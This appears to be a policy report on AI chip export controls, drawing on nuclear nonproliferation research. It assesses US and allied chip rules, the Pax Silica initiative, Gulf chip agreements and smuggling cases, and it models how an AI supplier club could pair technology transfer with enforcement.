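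In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) examined the IAEA's own assistance. They separated projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining to the handling of used fuel, from those in fields such as medicine and farming. States that received fuel-cycle help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is awkward for the IAEA, whose inspectors are supposed to detect weapons programmes. Here too, the help may not have been the cause, since a government interested in a bomb might ask for this kind of project. Either way, the IAEA can examine fuel-cycle requests more closely without adding scrutiny to medical projects.

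Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) reached a more reassuring conclusion. Miller looked at power reactors in operation or under construction rather than at agreements, and found that countries with such reactors were not significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that a power programme adds technical skill, but argues that it also attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and gives suppliers something to withhold. South Korea's decision in 1976 to give up a French reprocessing plant illustrates the second point. The country depended on the United States for reactors and the loans to pay for them, so it had a lot to lose by insisting on the plant.

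Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest. CIRUS was a research reactor that generated no electricity, so it would count as civil assistance in Fuhrmann's study but not as a power programme in Miller's. A state can receive training and a research reactor without depending on imported fuel. It would then have some of the skills needed to build a bomb while its suppliers had little leverage over it, and this may be the most dangerous combination.

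All these estimates are uncertain because only ten countries are known or believed to have acquired nuclear weapons. Dating the start of two or three programmes differently can change a result. Because programmes are so rare, assistance could also multiply the risk of one and still leave that risk low. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 0.2 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any year and that assistance triples it to 0.6 per cent. Over twenty years, the chance would rise from about 4 per cent to about 11 per cent. That would be a serious increase, but almost nine out of ten recipients would still not have started one.

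The studies support caution about fuel-cycle technology much more strongly than caution about nuclear medicine. They are weaker evidence on whether to sell power reactors, which probably depends on whether the supplier keeps some control over fuel and parts and whether its competitors would respect a decision to stop supplying.

### Whether adopting controls brings more technology

Donors also tell partner countries that export controls will attract high-technology trade by reassuring foreign suppliers. If this is true, helping these countries with controls would also help address their complaint about being denied technology, and suppliers would not have to give anything away.

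*Assessing the Economic Impact of Adopting Strategic Trade Controls* (Jones and Karreth, 2010), a study for the US State Department, tested the claim on 14 countries that had passed export-control laws between 1997 and 2005, including India, Israel, Pakistan, Singapore, Ukraine and several smaller European and Central Asian states. It generally compared each country's high-technology trade in the three years before the law with the three years after, separating imports from exports and trade with the United States from trade with the 15 older members of the EU.

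Their measure covered 219 categories of advanced products, from lasers and industrial robots to nuclear reactors. They allowed for the size and wealth of each economy, its population, its industry, foreign investment and the previous year's trade. They found no statistically significant negative effect from any new law. To their surprise, imports from the EU countries rose significantly after the laws.

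Finding no visible harm is useful because many governments fear that controls will damage their economies, but it doesn't prove that the laws did no harm. Trade in these products fluctuated from year to year, and with six or seven years of data for each of 14 countries, a modest loss could easily have gone undetected. Jones and Karreth also counted each system as starting when the law passed, whether or not anyone was enforcing it. In a country as slow to start licensing as the Philippines, the study would partly have measured the effect of a law that nobody was applying.

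The rise in imports from Europe is harder to attribute to export controls. Most of the 219 categories consist partly or entirely of uncontrolled goods, so better treatment by licensing officers could explain only part of an increase across all of them. The proposed mechanism also requires European governments to have refused many sales before the law. The 2022 refusal rate of about 2 per cent makes a large effect unlikely, unless refusals were much more common for countries without export-control laws or companies turned away many orders before applying for licences.

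Trade was also growing for other reasons. Jones and Karreth allowed for permanent differences between countries but not for changes that affected all of them in the same year, such as falling computer prices. If a country's technology imports were growing by 8 per cent a year anyway, average imports would be 36 per cent higher in the three years after a law than in the three years before it. They also adjusted for economic growth and earlier trade, which would remove some of this increase, but probably not all of it.

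Three of the 14 countries, Albania, Bulgaria and Croatia, were also moving closer to the EU during the period, adopting European rules and removing barriers to European goods. This could produce both an export-control law and more imports from Europe, without one causing the other. It would also help explain why the authors pointed to a rise in imports from Europe but not from the United States.

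Crystal Pryor and Keith Preble returned to the question in *Tracking the Implementation of Strategic Trade Controls* (2024). According to Maletta and colleagues, Pryor and Preble found that countries with export controls take a larger part in high-technology and dual-use trade, as both importers and exporters. This is only a correlation. Countries may have introduced controls because they already traded more of these goods, or because a supplier demanded controls before a large investment.

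### The Philippine testimony

Officials who run the new systems are more confident. Maletta and colleagues cite an interview with one of them, Janice Sacedon-Dimayacyac of the Philippine licensing office, for the claim that trade grew after controls. She first had to persuade local companies. The Philippine Department of Trade and Industry reports, in its account of another interview, that the companies initially doubted the controls were relevant to the economy and resisted them.

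Her superiors made the same argument. Ramon Lopez, then trade secretary, said in a statement from the Philippine Department of Trade and Industry that the government had used its controls to "convince more manufacturers to engage in strategic goods export". His undersecretary said investors had more confidence in the country as a safe location. In another text, the department linked the law to growing investor interest and to recovery from the pandemic.

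These officials talk to investors and may well have heard some praise the controls. But they were also defending a system that their own department ran and companies had resisted. In these statements, none of them named a factory that would have gone elsewhere without the law.

The export figures are also inconclusive. In February 2023 the government estimated that the country had exported $4.5 billion of strategic goods in 2022, according to Manila Bulletin's *PH exports of strategic goods likely reached $4.5 B in 2022* (2023). Sacedon-Dimayacyac later put the 2022 total at $13.9 billion. The earlier figure was an estimate, and the two may also count different things, such as goods shipped and goods covered by licences. Because these official figures differ threefold, neither is a sound basis for measuring growth, and there is no comparable figure for exports before the controls.

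### Who gains, and who pays

Officials and experts at seminars in South-East Asia have described the benefits more carefully. *Strategic Trade Controls in Southeast Asia* (Pryor and Fujii, 2021) summarises a 2020 meeting at which participants argued that developing countries gain mainly through imports of advanced technology, access to Western markets and the trust of suppliers. They expected less effect on exports, and acknowledged that the earlier studies had limited data and some used poor methods.

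Pacific Forum's *Seminar on Strategic Trade Controls in Southeast Asia* (2019) summarises an earlier meeting in Manila, where sceptics feared that controls would discourage investment and technology transfer. They also complained of long waits for export permits, and some argued that large multinational companies benefit more than small exporters.

That last concern is plausible. Pryor and Fujii report the counterargument that an internal compliance programme costs only a fraction of a company's annual revenue, but much of the cost is the same whatever the company's size. Spending $50,000 a year on a compliance officer and screening software would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $5 million and 0.001 per cent for one with sales of $5 billion. Some small exporters could therefore lose business even if national trade grew.

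Much of this evidence comes from a small group with an interest in the answer. The State Department office that ran the American EXBS programme commissioned Jones and Karreth's study because partner governments kept asking about the economic effects. EXBS also supported both seminars, and Pryor edited one of the reports before writing her own study with Preble. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and Jones and Karreth published their method, while the seminar reports include the sceptics' objections. But a government deciding whether to pass a law has good reason to want a study by someone who isn't trying to persuade it.

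### Testing for reverse causation

Researchers could start with the years before each law. If imports of controlled technology were already rising faster than in similar countries, growing trade probably encouraged the government to legislate, or something else caused both. A rise that began only after the licensing office opened would be better evidence that controls attract trade.

Researchers could also compare imports of controlled machine tools with imports of similar tools that need no licence. If foreign suppliers became more willing to sell because they worried less about diversion, imports of the controlled tools should rise more. General economic growth or a new trade agreement would tend to increase both. Chupilkin and colleagues used a similar method to detect sanctions evasion, and this comparison would run into the same mismatch between tariff codes and control lists.

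The reasons states passed their laws could provide a further test. The timing of the Emirati and Malaysian laws, for example, had more to do with relations with Washington than with a sudden rise in technology imports, which makes reverse causation less likely. But better relations with the United States could also increase trade without any help from the law, so researchers would need to check whether trade in uncontrolled goods rose just as much.

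The exporting countries' licensing offices have the most direct evidence. They could compare how long they took to approve sales to a country, and how often they refused them, before and after it introduced controls. If the approval time for a machine tool fell from eight months to two, the buyer would have gained something whatever happened to total trade. Suppliers could then promise other countries the same improvement, rather than telling them that investors will probably notice their controls.

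## What AI suppliers now restrict and offer

No supplier regime for AI exists in December 2026. The United States decides under its own law who may buy the most advanced AI chips, most of which American companies design, and a few allies license exports of the machines that make them. Washington also allows chip sales to chosen outsiders on conditions, much as nuclear suppliers do with reactors. China and the United Nations have offered developing countries mostly training, free software and plans for funding.

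### Which states control chips and chip-making equipment

The United States first required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the requirement to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan for an American designer can need an American licence even if it never enters the United States.

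The United States needed partners to control chip-making equipment, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits and Japanese companies supply many of the other tools. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands extended its controls to some older printing machines that September. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* summarises the American rules of December 2024, which revised the equipment controls again and added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

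The three governments coordinated in private and have not published their terms or announced a no-undercut rule. They would have struggled to use the Wassenaar Arrangement, because Russia can block changes there. Since September 2024 the United States has waived its licence requirement for some chip-making and quantum items going to states that control the same items. The waiver is a step towards a shared control list, but it covers machines more than finished AI chips.

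### Pax Silica

The closest thing to an AI supplier club is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips. By June 2026 it had 20 states and the European Union as members, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Its members include major suppliers such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, along with states that are not major suppliers, such as Greece and Kazakhstan.

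Pax Silica is much easier to join than the Australia Group. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the first summit without signing the declaration, Asia Times reports, and the organisers left India out. All three have since joined. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, takes part without signing, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Estonia entered as an observer, as Mussa reported in *Эстония присоединилась к возглавляемой США инициативе Pax Silica* (2026).

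Outsiders have joined Pax Silica for different reasons. An Emirati minister expected faster American approval of his country's investments and access to technology that many countries lack, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026). The Philippines joined in April 2026, and the United States announced plans for a 16-square-kilometre economic zone for the country, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Participants may also get faster handling of AI goods shipped through Panama under a scheme called Pax Pass. The scheme includes cargo verification, so it could reduce diversion as well as delays, but it had not started as of June.

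These are mostly plans. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reported in June that the US alliance on AI supplies had so far rested on declarations of principle. That month, 35 countries signed another declaration, on AI opportunities.

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 went a little further. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which carries the State Department's text, lists ten signatories: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set out a common understanding of which technologies are sensitive and proposed five working groups, including one on security and one on safe supply-chain hubs. (The text refers to "super intelligence", the term that an executive order now requires American agencies to use for AI.)

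Pax Silica does not yet coordinate its participants' controls. They have agreed only to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each keeps its own. The Netherlands did not sign, so the declaration does not bind the government that licenses ASML's machines. A common understanding of sensitive technologies could develop into a control list, and Pax Silica could become an AI supplier club.

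### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had already tried to cover every country with a single rule. In January 2025, during its last week in office, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national quota |
| Middle | Most other states, including India, Malaysia, Poland and the Gulf monarchies | About 50,000 chips per country from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 with an agreement |
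| Restricted | China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes, plus Macau | Sales effectively banned |

The legal quotas were in units of processing power, and the White House converted them into the advanced chips of the time.

A Malaysian university could have ordered 1,000 chips without a licence, because orders of up to about 1,700 needed none and did not count towards the country's quota. A Malaysian cloud company ordering 30,000 would have needed a licence and used three-fifths of the quota. A second company's order for another 30,000 would then have exceeded it.

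Malaysia would have had several ways to get more computing power. Its government could have signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security, which would have doubled the quota. A company could also have applied to become a validated operator. If it met American security standards, it could have bought up to about 320,000 chips over two years.

The third way was to rent from a foreign company such as Microsoft. A company based in the top tier could have obtained validation for its data centres worldwide. It would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. The United States had already introduced a version of validation for individual data centres in 2024, ThePrint reports, amid fears that chips could reach China through the Middle East.

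Like the NSG's 2011 rule on enrichment technology, the agreements made access depend partly on the buyer's export controls. Under the agreements, though, a state that didn't sign could still buy chips, but one that signed could buy twice as many. This gave governments a measurable incentive to improve their controls.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out whether it would have worked.

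The ranking placed ten EU members in the top tier and the other seventeen in the middle one, so Poland had a quota and Germany did not, although both belong to the same single market. Polish ministers and other middle-tier states objected, and the European Commission expressed concern on the day of the announcement. When the Commerce Department withdrew the rule, it cited damage to relations with "second tier" countries as one reason.

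It is unclear how much these complaints mattered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account, mentions protests from both industry and American partners. The new president also wanted to sell more chips, and he was in the Gulf that week to announce AI projects that would have been hard to fit within a quota of 50,000 chips.

BIS then went back to a narrower system. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), it required licences for exports to about 40 countries and to companies based in China and other embargoed states, wherever those companies operated. Malaysia and Poland could import chips without a quota, but the Gulf states still needed licences.

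### Chip agreements with the Gulf states

The Gulf states got their licences by negotiating with Washington one at a time. Information on the American authorisations in the next table comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) and the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Middle East Eye's *Microsoft receives licence to export thousands of AI chips to UAE* describes Microsoft's separate licence. Information on the Saudi company Humain's deliveries and plans comes from its own announcements, in Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA* and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Azernews' *Qatar and Israel set to receive half a million AI chips* relays the report of an Emirati delivery.

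| State | Authorised | Reported as delivered | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 chips for Humain (2025) | A first shipment at the end of 2025, size not given | About 6,000 from late 2026, then 21,000 from mid-2027 if the companies reach final agreements |
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 35,000 chips for the company G42 (2025), and tens of thousands for Microsoft | A first order in May 2026, size not given | A 5-gigawatt data-centre campus |
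| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 (November 2026) | None reported when the deal was announced | 100,000 for the state company QAI, 200,000 for American operators |

The companies want far more chips than these authorisations allow. Humain has spoken of installing up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, about 17 times the number Washington approved in 2025. Such announcements are a poor measure of how much computing power a country has.

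Even delivered chips may add little to a country's own capability. American companies will operate the data centres that receive two-thirds of Qatar's chips. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's latest plan. The host country gains investment, jobs and perhaps some local access, but an American company decides how to use most of the machines. Suppliers of enrichment plants do something similar when they sell centrifuges that the buyer's engineers cannot examine.

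The conditions are only partly public. In 2025, Humain and G42 had to accept security and reporting requirements. *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to Gulf state–backed AI firms* (Profit by Pakistan Today, 2025) says that the Emirates reportedly replaced Chinese systems, removed Chinese staff and sold related holdings, and that the Saudi safeguards remained secret. Qatar's agreement covers physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and BIS will monitor compliance.

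The Emirates gained better terms in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies receive AI chips without a licence. It also covers G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies named in Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026). Other companies can apply for the same status, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. This condition is unusual for a technology transfer because the Emirates would keep the data centres, but their main AI company would no longer be Emirati.

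BIS justified the change partly by praising the Emirates' export controls, and it keeps an officer there to help monitor trade. The Emirates belong to none of the four main regimes, so the change shows that a supplier can reward an outsider's controls with technology. But in the same document, BIS also cited military cooperation against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. A state with an equally good licensing office but no such cooperation or investment could not expect the same treatment.

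The Diffusion Rule at least specified what such a state had to do. Gulf-style agreements have no published criteria and seem to depend partly on money. According to Azernews, Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Washington intended to allow large exports only to allies that offered both strict security guarantees and investment in American AI. The agreements spare states the insult of being formally placed in a second tier, but they leave poorer states with no clear way to qualify.

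The American AI Exports Program is open to more countries. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create it. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government can support the ones it chooses with diplomacy and finance. A loan from an American export agency might let a poorer country buy a data centre it could not otherwise afford, though the country would have to repay it. The order itself set aside no money or chips for any country.

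### Smuggling through South East Asia

While Gulf states negotiated for AI chips, smugglers were sending chips to China through South East Asia, much as the Khan network had sent centrifuge parts through Dubai. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

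Court cases provide firmer figures, though charges are not proof.

- In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would use their servers. A minister said that the transactions were worth about $390 million, that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that they might contain Nvidia chips.
- In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people with sending 400 Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. They said that officers had stopped two further shipments, which included 50 newer chips.
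- In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro. They alleged that a South East Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million worth had gone to China in a few weeks of 2025. The defendants allegedly set up dummy servers for inspectors to count.

In October 2025 a businessman and his company pleaded guilty in a Texas case to their part in a scheme that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. The scheme did not depend on a route through South East Asia.

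The Singapore charges are for fraud, not for breaking an export control, because Singapore does not consider itself legally bound to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. Its prosecutors used a law that protects suppliers from deception. Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed, another Nvidia customer, has led to a dispute in Washington, where lawmakers are examining whether U.S. officials mishandled a diversion inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

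Malaysia responded on 14 July 2025 by requiring a permit for anyone exporting, transhipping or moving American AI chips through the country. They must also notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. Because the chips were not on Malaysia's control list, the government relied on the catch-all power in its 2010 trade law. Using that power was quick and gave customs officers a legal reason to hold a shipment. But the rule depends on exporters declaring the chips, which smugglers who mislabel servers will not do.

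It also covers only chips that leave the country. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a Malaysian data centre over the internet without moving any hardware. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Checking electricity use makes sense because dummy servers would use very little.

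### The November 2026 licensing rule

On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes all five as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. The same rule formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its scheme for validated data centres. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also removed a control on the weights of advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

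The rule also covers rented computing power. Suppose a data centre in Poland orders American chips and plans to rent the equivalent of 800 Nvidia H100 chips to a Chinese company. The limit is about 750, so the supplier needs a licence, although Poland is not on the list. Dividing the work between two linked data centres would not avoid the rule. If the data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes the supplier knows the use is prohibited.

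These checks address a form of diversion that customs officers cannot see. They also leave much of the work to the private supplier, which may be effective because Nvidia can refuse to ship more chips. But a Chinese company could divide its orders among several unconnected operators, each below the limit, and BIS would then have to notice a pattern that no single supplier could see.

The rule is likely to cause resentment in the five countries. American companies there can still receive chips without a licence if they meet reporting requirements, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as monthly. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore wait for a licence while an American competitor nearby receives its chips. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

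Membership of Pax Silica did not protect Singapore from the rule announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the same day as that press release. Israel also signed, and the rule prevents Israeli chip designers from qualifying for one of the simpler routes through the manufacturing controls. The timing was poor if AI suppliers want outsiders to value membership.

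Records released that week made the position harder to defend. BIS had approved more than 879,000 AI chips for Chinese customers between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Eastland and Ford report that 272,000 were for four large companies and that the chips were from an older generation (*US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*).

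The records mark the chips as approved but not shipped, so they do not show how many arrived. Nvidia has since stopped shipping its H200 to China, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*. An approved sale is not diversion, and the United States can reasonably want to choose which chips China receives. But a Thai official could fairly ask why Thailand needs a licence to buy chips when the aim is to keep them from companies that Washington was willing to supply.

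### What China and the United Nations offer

China's offer to developing countries began with training. In its AI capacity-building plan of September 2024, it promised to hold ten workshops and seminars for them by the end of 2025. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably based in Shanghai. Developing countries could have more say in that organisation than in Pax Silica, which began with an American text. But Li did not promise a budget or any quantity of computing power.

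China would have struggled to supply other countries with much hardware in 2025. An American official estimated that June that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and Chinese companies wanted more chips than they could get. The official was defending export controls, and production may have risen since.

Open-weight models are a more substantial transfer. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, adapt and run the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025, under a licence that allows commercial use. A university in Kenya could use it without asking any government, and no supplier could later withdraw it. American companies such as Meta and OpenAI have also published open-weight models.

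The university would still need chips to run R1. The full version has 671 billion parameters and typically needs a server with at least eight advanced AI chips, although smaller versions run on ordinary computers. Suppliers also cannot check how a recipient uses a model with open weights. The Diffusion Rule did not try to control open weights.

The UN's work is based largely on General Assembly Resolution 78/311, which China proposed and the Assembly adopted without a vote in July 2024. It calls on richer countries to help developing ones with AI skills, infrastructure and access, but is not binding and provides no money. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Unlike the chip agreements, these give every state a place to discuss the rules, but neither supplies computing power.

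In 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a voluntary global fund for AI, with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion. The Commerce Department values the chips in Qatar's agreement alone at tens of billions of dollars, but the smaller UN fund could still pay for shared computing centres in countries that no chip company considers a promising market. Like the 1540 Committee's assistance, the fund would depend on donors.

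## How an AI supplier club could pair outreach with capability transfer

The American chip agreements have gone to a few governments with money to invest, while most others have been offered training and free software. An AI supplier club could make a broader bargain, supplying AI capability to states outside the group in return for their help in preventing the diversion of chips and computing services. Training in export control alone would not be enough, because it does not give a state any AI to use.

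The club would have more leverage if it could take back what it supplies, because a state that has received something permanent can keep it and still tolerate smuggling. But a government may not want to build its hospitals' software on something a foreign supplier can switch off.

### What a club could supply

Six kinds of help would let a state use AI itself. The ratings below are rough judgements because nobody has run such a programme on a large scale.

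| Form of transfer | Value to the recipient | Running cost | Diversion risk | Can the club withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote computing | High, given skilled users and good internet | High for as long as access lasts | Moderate: a hidden customer could rent it | Yes, almost at once |
| Chips in monitored local data centres | Highest for states that want control of their data | High: power, staff and inspections | High: an operator could resell or sublet them | Only future deliveries |
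| Model access | Moderate to high, with few specialists needed | Low at first, rising with use | Low to moderate: shared accounts and misuse | Yes, almost at once |
| Open weights | Moderate to high for states with chips | Almost none for the supplier | The supplier has no control over use | No |
| Trained people | High over time, if they stay | Moderate | Low, though skills can move abroad | Only future places |
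| Safety-testing capacity | Moderate | Low to moderate | Low, though tests can reveal a model's weaknesses | Only updates and access to new models |

Most countries have little computing power of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* estimates in its summary that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent.<br>

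That leaves about 5 per cent for everyone else, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* concludes that mid-sized economies probably can't build the most advanced models on their own.

Remote computing would be the quickest way to share some of this capacity. A researcher in Nairobi can log in to a data centre in another country without anyone shipping chips. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, point out that a supplier can grant, adjust or withdraw this access, and that the recipient avoids a large investment in hardware. They distinguish services that rent out the machines themselves, which suit specialists, from services with ready-made tools, which suit a ministry that only wants a working application. Providers could also classify what customers are running, to check that nobody is training a high-risk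 model on the shared capacity. There is plenty of room for this kind of help in Africa, where cloud computing penetration is 15 per cent, against 71 per cent in Europe, according to the UN Development Programme's *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power*.

According to WATHI's *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)*, most poorer countries begin with donor-supported cloud computing, often based abroad, and later call for their own infrastructure because they want control over their data and expect lower costs. Local chips are harder for the club to supervise than cloud access. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a possible remedy, in which checks built into the hardware let a buyer prove it is meeting the licence conditions. Honest companies in suspect countries might welcome this, since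 at present they can only promise to comply. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that such mechanisms do not yet meet the standard international agreements would need. Until they do, the club would have to rely on inspectors, whom smugglers can try to fool with dummy servers.

Model access lets people use a company's AI over the internet while the model stays on the company's computers. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a month of moderate use of one leading model cost about $18 at early 2025 prices. That was roughly 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. A club could have paid for access for 10,000 such users for about $2.2 million a year, so model access is a cheap place to start, although heavier users would cost much more.

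Open weights cost the club even less but give it no leverage, because states that tolerate smuggling can download them just as easily.

Training people also has a lasting benefit, though not always for the country that needs them. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only one-fifth of AI researchers trained in India had stayed there in 2022. A club that pays for doctorates abroad may train staff for its own companies unless it also funds research posts in the students' home countries.

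Safety-testing capacity means the tools, methods and staff needed to find out what a model can do and where it fails. A health ministry could use it to check a model's medical advice in Swahili before buying the system. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that if the British and American AI safety institutes shared their evaluation methods and early research, more countries could contribute to the same work. Both institutes had limited capacity, so they would gain too. Unlike subsidised access to a chatbot, testing skills also give a small state something to contribute when governments discuss the rules.

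These forms of help depend on each other. Computing power is of little use without people who can run it or reliable internet access, which about a third of the world's population lacks. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. For some countries, laying a fibre-optic cable would be the most useful first contribution to AI.

### When enforcement pays

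A simple model shows how large the club's offer would have to be. Suppose club access is worth V to a government each year. Enforcing the controls costs the government c, mostly for licensing officers, customs checks and inspections of data centres. If the government tolerates diversion instead, it saves c and gains g, perhaps from port business or the goodwill of a powerful neighbour. But each year there is a chance p that the club finds out and suspends the government's access for n years.

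The expected loss from tolerating diversion is therefore p × n × V. Enforcement pays if

p × n × V > g + c

The model assumes that enforcement prevents all diversion, and it values a benefit three years away the same as one today. The figures in the next table are invented. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and p is 0.3 throughout.

| Case | V | n | p × n × V | g + c | Does enforcement pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
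| Large programme | 200 | 3 | 180 | 60 | Yes |
| Small programme | 20 | 3 | 18 | 60 | No |
| Large programme, but a rival would replace 150 | 50 | 3 | 45 | 60 | No |
| Large programme with one year of funding | 200 | 1 | 60 | 60 | No, it only breaks even |
| Small programme, with the club paying 45 of the enforcement cost | 20 | 3 | 18 | 15 | Yes |

With these figures, V has to exceed about $67 million a year. Existing programmes look small by comparison. Dennis and colleagues report that an American-led partnership pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries, and that the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million to finance AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023. These sums do not measure V directly, because access can be worth more to the recipient than it costs the supplier. Still, $100 million shared among ten countries would probably leave each in the position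 of the small programme.

A rival supplier weakens the threat of suspension because a suspended state loses only what it cannot replace. The club could restore the incentive in the third case by raising the yearly chance of detection above 0.4, making the suspension longer than four years, or offering something the rival can't match.

The last case shows how the two kinds of help work together. Suppose the $60 million consists of $50 million in enforcement costs and $10 million in gains from smuggling. If the club pays $45 million of the costs, only $15 million remains, and even a small programme is worth protecting. Capability transfer raises V. Control assistance lowers c but can't reduce g. If smuggling were worth $30 million to the government, the small programme would not be enough reward for enforcing the rules, however much free training the club provided.

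Mistaken suspensions also weaken the incentive to enforce. Smugglers deceive honest officials, so the club might suspend a state that had been enforcing the rules properly. If the yearly chance of such a mistake were 0.2, enforcement would reduce the risk of suspension only from 0.3 to 0.2. The expected saving from enforcement in the large programme would fall from $180 million to $60 million, which is less than enforcement would cost.

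The model represents a government as one decision-maker, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Universities and software companies would receive most of V, the customs service would bear much of c, and a few well-connected traders might collect g. A suspension could therefore hurt thousands of researchers without affecting the minister who protects the smugglers. The club would do better to supply something that the finance ministry or the president's office would also miss.

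### Testing the published proposals

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) comes closest to describing this bargain. Members would regulate their most advanced AI for safety, share its benefits, and use export controls to keep non-members from undermining either commitment. The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute, especially for the benefit of members in the Global South. Recipients could choose from options including subsidised model access, help with adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write the terms from the beginning.

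He also identifies the main danger, that a state could leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received. Most of the benefits he proposes avoid this. The club can cut off reserved computing and model access, and although it can't recover cash it has already spent, that cash doesn't hand the departing state a dangerous model. His proposal is more vulnerable to a rival supplier. It works only if the United States and its allies can exclude others from advanced hardware, and he accepts that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken it unless China joined.

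*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by Belfield, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict the most advanced chips to participating states. An excluded country could regain access by complying. The threat of exclusion could work well against a country planning large data centres, but it means little to one that can't afford the chips. V is close to zero for that country, so the club would have to start supplying it with something before it could threaten to stop.

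*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, for meeting minimum standards of AI oversight. Certified states could then refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also deny those states specialised chips. Access to certified markets would be worth far more to most countries than a donor programme.

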